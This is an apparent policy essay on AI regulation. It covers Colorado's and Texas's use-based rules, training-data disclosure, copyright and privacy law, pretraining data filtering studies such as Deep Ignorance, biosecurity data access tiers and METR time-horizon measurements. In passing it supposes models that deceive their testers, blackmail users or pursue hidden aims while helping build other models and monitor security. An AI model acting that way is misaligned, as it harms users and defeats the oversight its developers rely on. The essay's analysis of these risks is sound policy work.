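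- The developer tells the deployer what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it, and where it performs badly.
- Before using the tool, the deployer gives notice, which can be a prominent link on the application page.
- Within 30 days of a rejection, it explains in plain language what part the tool played.
- The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a trained person with the power to overrule the tool to look again, if that is commercially reasonable. She cannot demand a correction of the score itself.

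Each violation of the law can cost up to $20,000, and only the attorney general can sue (National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026)). The new law has no exemption for small businesses, so it would cover the 20-person agency.

The new duties directly address one weakness of lawsuits, which is that rejected applicants seldom find out that software was involved. They do much less to reveal bias. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the tool passes 100 of the men and 60 of the women, the women's chance is 60 percent of the men's, well below the 80 percent that American regulators adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978. But the 900 rejected men and 940 rejected women would get the same notice, and a reviewer who looked again at one woman's file might find nothing wrong with it. Only someone who compared the totals would see the pattern. The new law lets deployers decide whether to look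 for such patterns, which the old law required them to do.

Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* predicts that many companies will keep testing anyway, because ordinary discrimination law still applies and the new act stops them from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination. That seems likely for a large bank with a legal department, but the small agency may not think to test.

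The details remain in dispute. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months to comply and complained that officials had never estimated the cost (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. Colorado adopted its final rules in November 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI, which is challenging the act, then had 28 days to ask a federal court to block it (Moore & Van Allen, 2026, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*). If xAI does so, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules.

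### The trouble with a job advertisement

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use make sense, but they doubt that such rules can deal with the most advanced systems. One reason is that a deployer cannot see faults that arose during training. A hospital, for example, cannot tell whether a model has learned to deceive the people who test it. Another is that the user is sometimes the person in danger. If a model might blackmail its users, it would be absurd for a law to make them responsible for preventing it.

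Deployers can find some faults without looking inside the model. An employer can count how many women its hiring tool rejects, and banks have long compared a model's predictions with the results. Such checks work for common, measurable faults but fail for rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 times, a hospital that asks it 10,000 questions a year will get about one such answer every ten years. A developer whose model answers a billion questions a year will produce 10,000 such answers, and is much better placed to notice the fault.

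Another objection is that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. A witness told Canada's parliament that people would use such a model in healthcare one day and in space exploration the next, according to openparliament.ca. Legislators can partly avoid this problem if, as Colorado does, they list the decisions that matter to people, regardless of the tool used to make them. They can also let officials extend the list. The European Commission can add uses to the EU's list, but only within the eight existing areas. A danger outside those areas would need new legislation.

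Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that use-based rules can cost more than rules for developers, because they apply to so many more organisations. Ball had made the point earlier in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it could include small choices leading up to the final one.

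A business that advertises a job on social media might have to write an impact assessment first, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement and so affects who can apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer that asked a language model to help write the job description could face the same requirement. They fear that companies would leave every decision about such uses to senior managers and lawyers, when new technology usually spreads best if ordinary employees can experiment with it.

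The advertiser in the example is a small business, but according to the same paper, HB 1709 exempted companies that count as small under federal rules. A mid-sized employer would still have had the problem. With invented figures, 100,000 employers spending $3,000 each on an assessment would spend $300 million in total, while ten frontier developers spending $5 million each on safety tests would spend $50 million. These totals don't settle which is the better use of the money, because no test at the developer would show how one employer's instructions had skewed its hiring.

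Better drafting can remove much of the excess. Colorado's AI law excludes advertising, search and tools that an individual uses only to draft or summarise text for human review. It also excludes general-purpose language models, as long as nobody markets or configures them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid that use (National Law Review, *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions*, 2026). Texas replaced HB 1709 with a narrower law, in force since January 2026, which forbids only AI meant to discriminate unlawfully, so a tool that marked women down by accident would not break it.

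These exclusions have a drawback, because job advertisements can discriminate. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought advertisements on Facebook in 2019 and let the platform decide who saw them. Some advertisements for timber jobs reached an audience 90 percent male, while some for supermarket cashiers reached one 85 percent female, although the researchers had requested the same audience for both. A woman who never saw a job advertisement would get no rejection notice. Putting the duty on the platform, which runs the algorithm and can measure the result, would make more sense than putting it on every business that wants to fill a vacancy.

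### When developers use their own models

Sector rules apply when AI is used to treat patients, drive cars or assess borrowers. Before then, a frontier developer may use a new model for months to write software, protect its network or help design the next model. Medical and banking regulators have no reason to examine this work. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Colorado's act covers a developer that uses AI to rank its own job applicants, but not one that uses AI to run its experiments.

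Sector rules can apply to some of a developer's internal uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a developer used a powerful model to trade on the financial markets, a rule on that use could address part of the risk. But they also describe a model with hidden aims that helps to build other models or monitors the developer's security. A fault could pass into later systems before any hospital or bank bought one. The hospital's regulator would see only the finished product and have no records of how the fault arose.

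The break-in at Hugging Face began during a developer's internal test and had victims outside the developer, but they were not the patients, drivers or borrowers whom rules on particular uses might protect. Laws against computer crime apply to such an attack only once it has begun. A duty to isolate the test properly, or to have someone ready to stop it, would have to apply to the developer before then.

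A legislature could try to close this gap by classifying advanced AI research as a high-risk use. Governments already do something similar in biology. An American laboratory must register before it works with certain dangerous germs and toxins, even if it never sells anything. An equivalent rule for AI would need to distinguish a frontier experiment from a student's project, probably by the computing power or money involved. It would cover much the same companies as a law on frontier developers, and for much the same reasons.

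## Can training data be used to control what AI can do?

Laboratories that study dangerous germs produce data about them, and a model trained on that data may learn things that a government would rather few people knew. Regulating the data could be much more precise than regulating chips, because a model trained without data on one narrow subject may still be good at all the others.

A test in *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for tracing abilities back to training data, suggests that an ability can depend heavily on a small part of that data. The researchers scored each token in a model's fine-tuning data by how much it had helped the model answer questions on hazardous biology, then retrained the model without the top-scoring tenth. The model's error on those questions rose about 21 times as much as when they removed a random tenth.

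But data is also hard to control. Copying it costs almost nothing, and an archive that deletes a dataset cannot delete the copies on other people's servers. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that developers can buy from offshore brokers or scrape websites beyond a state's reach. Models can also generate training data, so a small model might learn a forbidden subject by distillation from a larger one trained on it.

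Some suppliers of training data are easier to supervise. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a description of a market in which two companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, sell expert-labelled examples to roughly a dozen leading laboratories. New measurements of viruses require trained staff and expensive equipment, which limits who can produce them. A restriction is most likely to work when few people can produce the data and nobody has published it yet.

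Most existing rules on training data have other aims, such as informing customers, paying authors or protecting privacy. They have much less effect on what a model can do.

### Disclosure in California and the EU

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems that the state's residents can use. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data covering twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, whether the developer bought them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work.

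xAI sued to block the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), it argued that the law was too vague, would destroy its trade secrets and took its property without compensation. It also claimed a violation of its right to free speech. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, but Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule it constitutional. He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

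xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered that the summary is commercial speech, which helps customers choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). American courts give governments more freedom to require factual statements about a product than to compel other kinds of speech. In mid-2026, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected the appeals court to rule before the end of the year, and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. Congress could also displace the law, as one federal draft would.

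The EU AI Act requires a similar summary for general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, the developer names the large public datasets it used, describes any licensed, user or artificial data, and lists the top 10 percent of web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

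A newspaper could use such a list to find out that a developer had copied its website. A regulator worried about biological weapons would learn much less, because "scientific papers" describes both harmless and hazardous collections. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends AB 2013 by arguing that technology companies withhold too much about their systems from the public. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but a developer that discloses its training data can still train on any of it.

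### Copyright decides who gets paid

Copyright could restrict training data if authors were able to refuse permission. In the United States that depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Three federal judges reached different results in 2025:

- **Thomson Reuters v. Ross:** Ross had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool. The judge found that this was not fair use, and Ross appealed.
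- **Bartz v. Anthropic:** The judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not.
- **Kadrey v. Meta:** Meta won because the authors had not produced enough evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. The judge added that in many other cases such training would be illegal.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. The settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, and a judge gave it preliminary approval in September 2025. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete any models.

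Even if authors won all their copyright lawsuits against AI developers, it would do little to limit dangerous abilities. Copyright protects how an author expresses a fact, but not the fact itself, so a developer could pay somebody to write a new account of the same science. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a collective licensing proposal that would let developers lawfully train on copyrighted works if the owners were paid. That might be fairer to authors, but it would make more material available for training.

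### Privacy law and the deletion of models

Privacy regulators have gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition after misleading them about it. Everalbum had to delete the models as well as the photographs. In 2022 the FTC applied the same remedy under a children's privacy law to the company formerly called Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without their parents' consent.

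Deleting the model matters because a company that had to give up only the photographs would keep what it had learned from them. This works well for a small model built largely from unlawful data. It is much harder to justify for a general-purpose model that cost $100 million to train. Suppose a developer unlawfully included 500,000 tokens of one person's messages in a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

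500,000 ÷ 15 trillion = 1 in 30 million

A court would probably hesitate to order the destruction of the whole model over such a small share, even if the messages were very sensitive. The developer could leave the messages out of the next model, or block answers that reveal them. California has made clear that its privacy law covers personal information in an AI system's output. Its Delete Act aims to let residents make a single request for data brokers to delete their information, which could keep it out of future training sets.

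Researchers have tried to remove knowledge of particular subjects from trained models, a process called unlearning. So far, a little more training can usually restore that knowledge. Several groups have therefore tried to keep hazardous material out of the training data from the start.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn general biology without learning material relevant to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each, and compared those trained on unfiltered data with those trained on filtered data. For safety, they used questions about related but harmless knowledge instead of the weapons-relevant material itself.

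The filter worked in two stages. A program searched each document for terms from a list, and more than 90 percent of the documents passed without further checks. The researchers then used a small language model to choose which of the rest to remove. In a stricter version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, about 8 percent of the main collection. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training took.

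When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on the hazardous questions. They did somewhat better when the same questions were multiple-choice, possibly because a model can sometimes eliminate wrong answers without knowing the subject. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

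O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did. Further training on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly undid the best of the added safeguards.

Three hundred million tokens is still only about one part in 1,800 of the text used to train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing power for such an attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the extra training is cheap but expect good data to be the obstacle. The harmless dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and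 a dangerous one might need rarer expertise.

### What the 2026 experiments add

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a page that was mostly about something else could stay. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power.

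On that measure, a model given 7 × 10^20 operations of filtered training would learn only as much medicine as one given 10^17 operations of ordinary training. A compute threshold would not reflect this difference, because it is based on the number of operations and not on the content of the training data.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models trained on proteins instead of language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. On one task involving viral proteins, increasing model size improved the filtered models only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones. On the same task with other proteins, it improved them 99 percent as much.

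The filter was precise, but retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that retraining could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Anyone can download most protein data, so the people retraining these models did not face the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues were counting on.

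In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the gap harder to fill. While training a model with 1 billion parameters on filtered text, they repeatedly adjusted it to make it worse at the unwanted subject, again medicine. To undo the effect, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Nobody yet knows whether this would work on a frontier model.

According to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the original filtered models may have been so resistant partly because of how they happened to represent what they had learned, and not only because of what they had never read. If so, a developer could prove that it had removed every hazardous document and still not know how easily somebody could retrain the model. A law that required filtering would therefore also need to require tests of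 the finished model.

The models in these experiments are all small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as DeepSeek's V3. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the frontier developer Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that removing only material directly about chemical and biological weapons had made relatively little difference to its models' abilities. He thought that removing enough to make a larger difference would probably mean losing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He gave no measurements, and a 2025 Anthropic study had found more encouraging results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the outcome depended on the size of the models or the quality of the filters.

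Rathi and Radford say that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what their filtering removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and says that filters for individual harms will come later.

### Looking the answer up, and the cost to science

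A model can still use information that was left out of its training data if it encounters that information later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. Many AI systems now search the web, so gaps in training data may matter less each year.

One reply is that somebody who can already find the passage needs little help from the model. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can find hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together, which an untrained person may be unable to do. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, added after training, made models worse at using hazardous passages. But no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. A company that hosts its own model can also monitor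 requests and block some searches.

The other objection is that filtering may hold back useful science, since the same knowledge of viruses can be used to make vaccines or weapons. Filtering left much of the biology in Rathi and Radford's models but removed most of the medical knowledge, and few people would want a general-purpose chatbot without it.

A developer that hosts its models could offer two versions. Most customers would get the one trained on filtered data, and approved scientists would get one that includes the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the model stays filtered but can search a restricted database when a trusted user asks. Either would hinder science less than filtering alone, but someone would have to decide whom to trust, and anyone who stole the fuller model would get the knowledge that filtering was meant to withhold.

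### Graded access to biological data

If retraining is cheap whenever the data is public, a government may do better to control the data than to rely on each developer's filter. At present there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so developers have to guess, the biosecurity researcher Jaspreet Pannu told Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, of which Pannu is an author, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

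| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly everything in biology | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that might cause pandemics in animals | Users who have proved their identity |
| 3 | Traits that make viruses dangerous to people | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
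| 4 | Changes that could make a pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their program to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. The system could also block the export of the weights of any model trained there. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers analyse health records in a similar way, though such systems have not yet handled large-scale AI training.

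The restrictions would cover only new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already online. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would classify their projects before collecting any data. Bloomfield and colleagues want deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, partly because American scientists have waited months for access to genetic data and found some refusals arbitrary. They would also apply the rules to private companies, which many American research rules cover only when the company takes public money.

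NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes adding similar tiers for the finished tools, with checks on who may use them. These checks would help where a tool has learned from data that is already public, but only if its developer has not released the weights.

The levels may rest on a wrong assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most dangerous abilities to depend on laboratory measurements of what a virus does, because its genetic sequence alone reveals little about how it spreads. But they acknowledge that several models already predict some viral traits from sequences alone. Sequences are plentiful and mostly public, so if larger models can do much more with them, restricting new measurements would protect less than the researchers hope.

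Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any germ causing a significant outbreak, but the timing would depend on who decides that one has begun. Scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. An exemption that depended on such a declaration would have taken effect almost three weeks after the genome was published.

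### Who counts as a supplier, and is data speech?

A law on "data suppliers" would be hard to draft. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a narrow definition could miss companies that scrape the web, while a broad one could burden Wikipedia or individual bloggers. The cost of complying might also leave the market to a few large suppliers. The biological proposal avoids much of this by defining the data rather than the supplier. A university and a drug company that measured the same trait of the same virus would have the same duties. This is possible because experts can describe such data fairly precisely. It would be much harder to describe "data that makes a chatbot manipulative".

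American law poses another obstacle. Vermont once required a doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell that doctor's prescribing records for use in drug marketing. The Supreme Court struck the law down in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) and said that creating and sharing information is speech. Curl and Rozenshtein infer that courts could apply demanding review to restrictions on collecting, selling or using training data.

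Vermont's law was unusually vulnerable to legal challenge because it singled out marketers and let others use the same records. The court suggested that a more consistent privacy law might have survived. A rule on pathogen data could treat every user alike, and preventing a pandemic is a stronger reason than discouraging drug advertising. But the rule would still restrict information because of its content, which American courts view with suspicion.

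The government has more freedom to set conditions on research it pays for or databases it runs. Those conditions would not cover privately funded laboratories, which Bloomfield and colleagues particularly want to include. Going further is difficult, as a 1979 case shows. A federal judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

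### Knowledge is easier to remove than behaviour

Filtering training data seems to be much better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing bad habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency to insult people or obey harmful requests can arise from almost any text. If they are right, filtering will not stop a model from flattering a vulnerable teenager or deceiving its testers.

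Better training data can make AI hiring tools less unfair, but it may not remove the unfairness entirely. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool. The tool had learned from ten years of mostly male applications to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers made it ignore such terms but could not be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. A rule requiring representative data would have helped, but someone would still have had to check whom the tool rejected.

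Data rules are poorly suited to preventing attacks on a power grid, because defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge of software, and a model without it would program badly. A chatbot that gives false medical advice may need more medical data, as long as the data is accurate. Data rules are most promising for biological weapons, where some of the important knowledge is specialised, expensive to produce and not yet public. Even there, they can only delay someone who can produce the data independently, and every new measurement published without restriction shortens the delay.

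## Can regulation keep up with AI?

A restriction on pathogen data has to take effect before scientists publish the data. Most AI rules have a similar deadline, because safety tests are most useful before a model is released, and export limits before the chips leave the country. When a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it, legal scholars call this the pacing problem. Marchant, in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI develops far faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow. Wallach and Marchant warn that rules rushed out for a new technology will probably be obsolete by the time they become law, so the public gets either no regulation or bad regulation.

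### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma behind the pacing problem. Early in a technology's life, a government can change its course fairly easily but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. Once the harm is obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). AI companions went through both stages within a few years. In 2021 hardly anyone could have said whether they would harm lonely teenagers. By the time parents sued, the companies had millions of users and a business to defend.

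Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He wanted governments to favour decisions whose mistakes they could discover early and correct easily, to keep alternatives open, and to prefer many small units to a few huge ones. AI is a mixed case by these standards. A developer can withdraw a faulty hosted model within days, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or a published dataset. A data centre that costs billions of dollars is the kind of large, specialised unit that Collingridge distrusted.

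Governments have often done better than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of managing pollution, nuclear power and aviation. Carmakers put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators made them clean up the exhaust, but regulators did catch up, because chemists understood the pollutants even when the engines were new. Nuclear accidents were much harder to predict, but a few competent organisations ran the reactors, so regulators could require several layers of protection and make operators learn from minor failures.

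AI fits these patterns only in part. Robotaxis are new, but people already understand collisions. A general-purpose model is closer to a technology whose abilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined", which the article puts among the hardest cases. Frontier developers resemble nuclear operators in being few and technically skilled, but thieves can copy a model's weights, which they can't do with a reactor.

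### How long do rules take?

The table compares some AI rules with an American car standard. The last date in each row is when authorities could first punish a breach, though the first penalty may come much later.

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | First applied | Enforceable | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
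| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | August 2028 | 7 years 4 months |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| US chip export rule | No public proposal | 7 October 2022 | 7 to 21 October 2022 | October 2022 | 2 weeks at most |
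| US standard for rear-view cameras in cars | December 2010 | March 2014 | May 2016 | May 2016 | 5 years 5 months |

Congress ordered the camera standard in 2008 and set a deadline of early 2011, but the Department of Transportation missed it by three years. SB 53 looks quick partly because California had already spent most of 2024 debating SB 1047. The state took almost two years, counting from that bill's introduction.

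The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI law treated AI much like any other product and focused on its uses. Hadfield (2026) recalls in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and led to major last-minute revisions. Legislators then added duties for general-purpose models.

The EU could not keep to the Act's timetable. The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It gave builders and deployers of the listed systems another 16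 months. During that time, a European employer can use the biased hiring tool without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

### How fast does capability grow?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can do. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, have models attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They call this length the model's time horizon.

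| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March cut METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The figure for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, with a METR interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

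On 20 November 2026, METR published a new edition with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on judgment than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

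Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index is useful for ranking models, but it does not show how much more a model scoring 167 can do than one scoring 150. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, argues that benchmarks in general have this problem, because a small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none.

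METR's measure at least has a familiar unit, so it is easier to set beside the time a law takes. Several recent estimates put the doubling time of the horizon at about four months. If legislators take a year to make a rule:

12 months ÷ 4 months = 3 doublings

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If the best model could manage a two-hour task when they started, its successors could manage a 16-hour task when they finished. In the two weeks the chip rule took, the length of task that models could manage would have grown by only about 8 percent.

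The result is close to what happened while California was making SB 53. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite a study that put the best systems' horizon at about 40 minutes in January 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the law took effect a year later, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table, eight times as long. The match is partly luck, since the figures come from different editions and the later correction may have reduced the second one. By then, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had found a yearly schedule too slow for the International AI Safety Report, which advises governments, and had started to publish updates in between.

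The horizon's yearly growth depends heavily on its doubling time. The horizon would grow a little over threefold in a year at the seven-month doubling time METR measured for 2019 to 2025, and about seventeenfold at the 89-day doubling time METR estimated in January for the period since 2024.

Critics also dispute whether the horizon measures anything that matters. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR drew its human testers from a small, biased sample. It also argues that the original tasks were unlike real work because they could be scored automatically, involved no other people or agents, and seldom penalized mistakes. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10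 percent. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the eightfold rise between 6.6 and 10, so this uncertainty changes the calculation fairly little. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

Increasing a model's time horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth in horizons less impressive and the growth since 2025 more impressive.

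In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. He finds that models finish far shorter tasks in this work than the charts predict, and that at OpenAI the length of these tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. The records could understate what a model can do, because staff may give it short tasks in order to check its work often. But they are still better evidence of how much work companies hand over to AI than a benchmark is.

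Some evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but is very unsure of that number. It also warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

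### What the sum leaves out

The danger from a model does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. Some harms, such as false medical advice from a chatbot, require no long tasks. Others become possible only when a model can complete every step of a plan, so the risk might stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly. METR's results suggest that harms with a clear test of success will grow fastest. For example, an attacker knows at once whether a computer break-in worked, and a model can be trained on that signal. It is much harder to train a model to judge which political target would cause the most disruption.

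Adoption is also slower than invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In medicine and criminal justice, organisations adopt new tools slowly because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators oversee their work. On this view, lawmakers have much more time than a chart of AI capabilities implies, and they should use it to make society more resilient instead of trying to limit models they do not yet understand.

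Language models still appear to be missing from the FDA's list of medical devices almost four years after ChatGPT's release, which supports the view that hospitals adopt AI slowly. A hospital has to buy a tool, test it and train its staff, so a regulator that needs two years to write rules for hospital AI may be quick enough. But patients can ask a chatbot at home before any of these steps are finished.

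Hadfield rejects the idea that AI is a normal technology. She expects it to disrupt the legal system itself, for example when autonomous agents sign contracts and nobody can identify the person behind them. Her argument depends on agents becoming as capable as their developers hope, which she treats as an open question. But attackers and frontier developers are already exceptions to slow adoption. Criminals don't need approval to try a new model, and developers use their own models before anyone else can. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI had transformed at least one industry within about a year.

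### Which lever can act soonest?

Export controls can bind a company on the day officials announce them. In August 2022, six weeks before issuing a general rule, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its best chips to China. Officials can skip the public consultation that domestic rules usually require, because the law treats export controls as foreign affairs. But they can drop such rules just as quickly. The Commerce Department abandoned the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Even a rule that lasts takes time to have an effect, because the chips a customer already owns keep working for years.

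Statutes on developers take longer, from one year for SB 53 to five for the EU Act. New York's RAISE Act takes just under two years, from its introduction in March 2025 to its start in January 2027. Laws on particular uses can be the slowest, as the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's abandoned act show, because they affect so many organisations that can ask for more time.

Sector regulators vary most in how fast they act. Their existing authority lets them move quickly but does not require it. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes of automated cars, and the requirement took effect within weeks. American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk in 2011, then waited 15 years to issue their next main letter on the subject.

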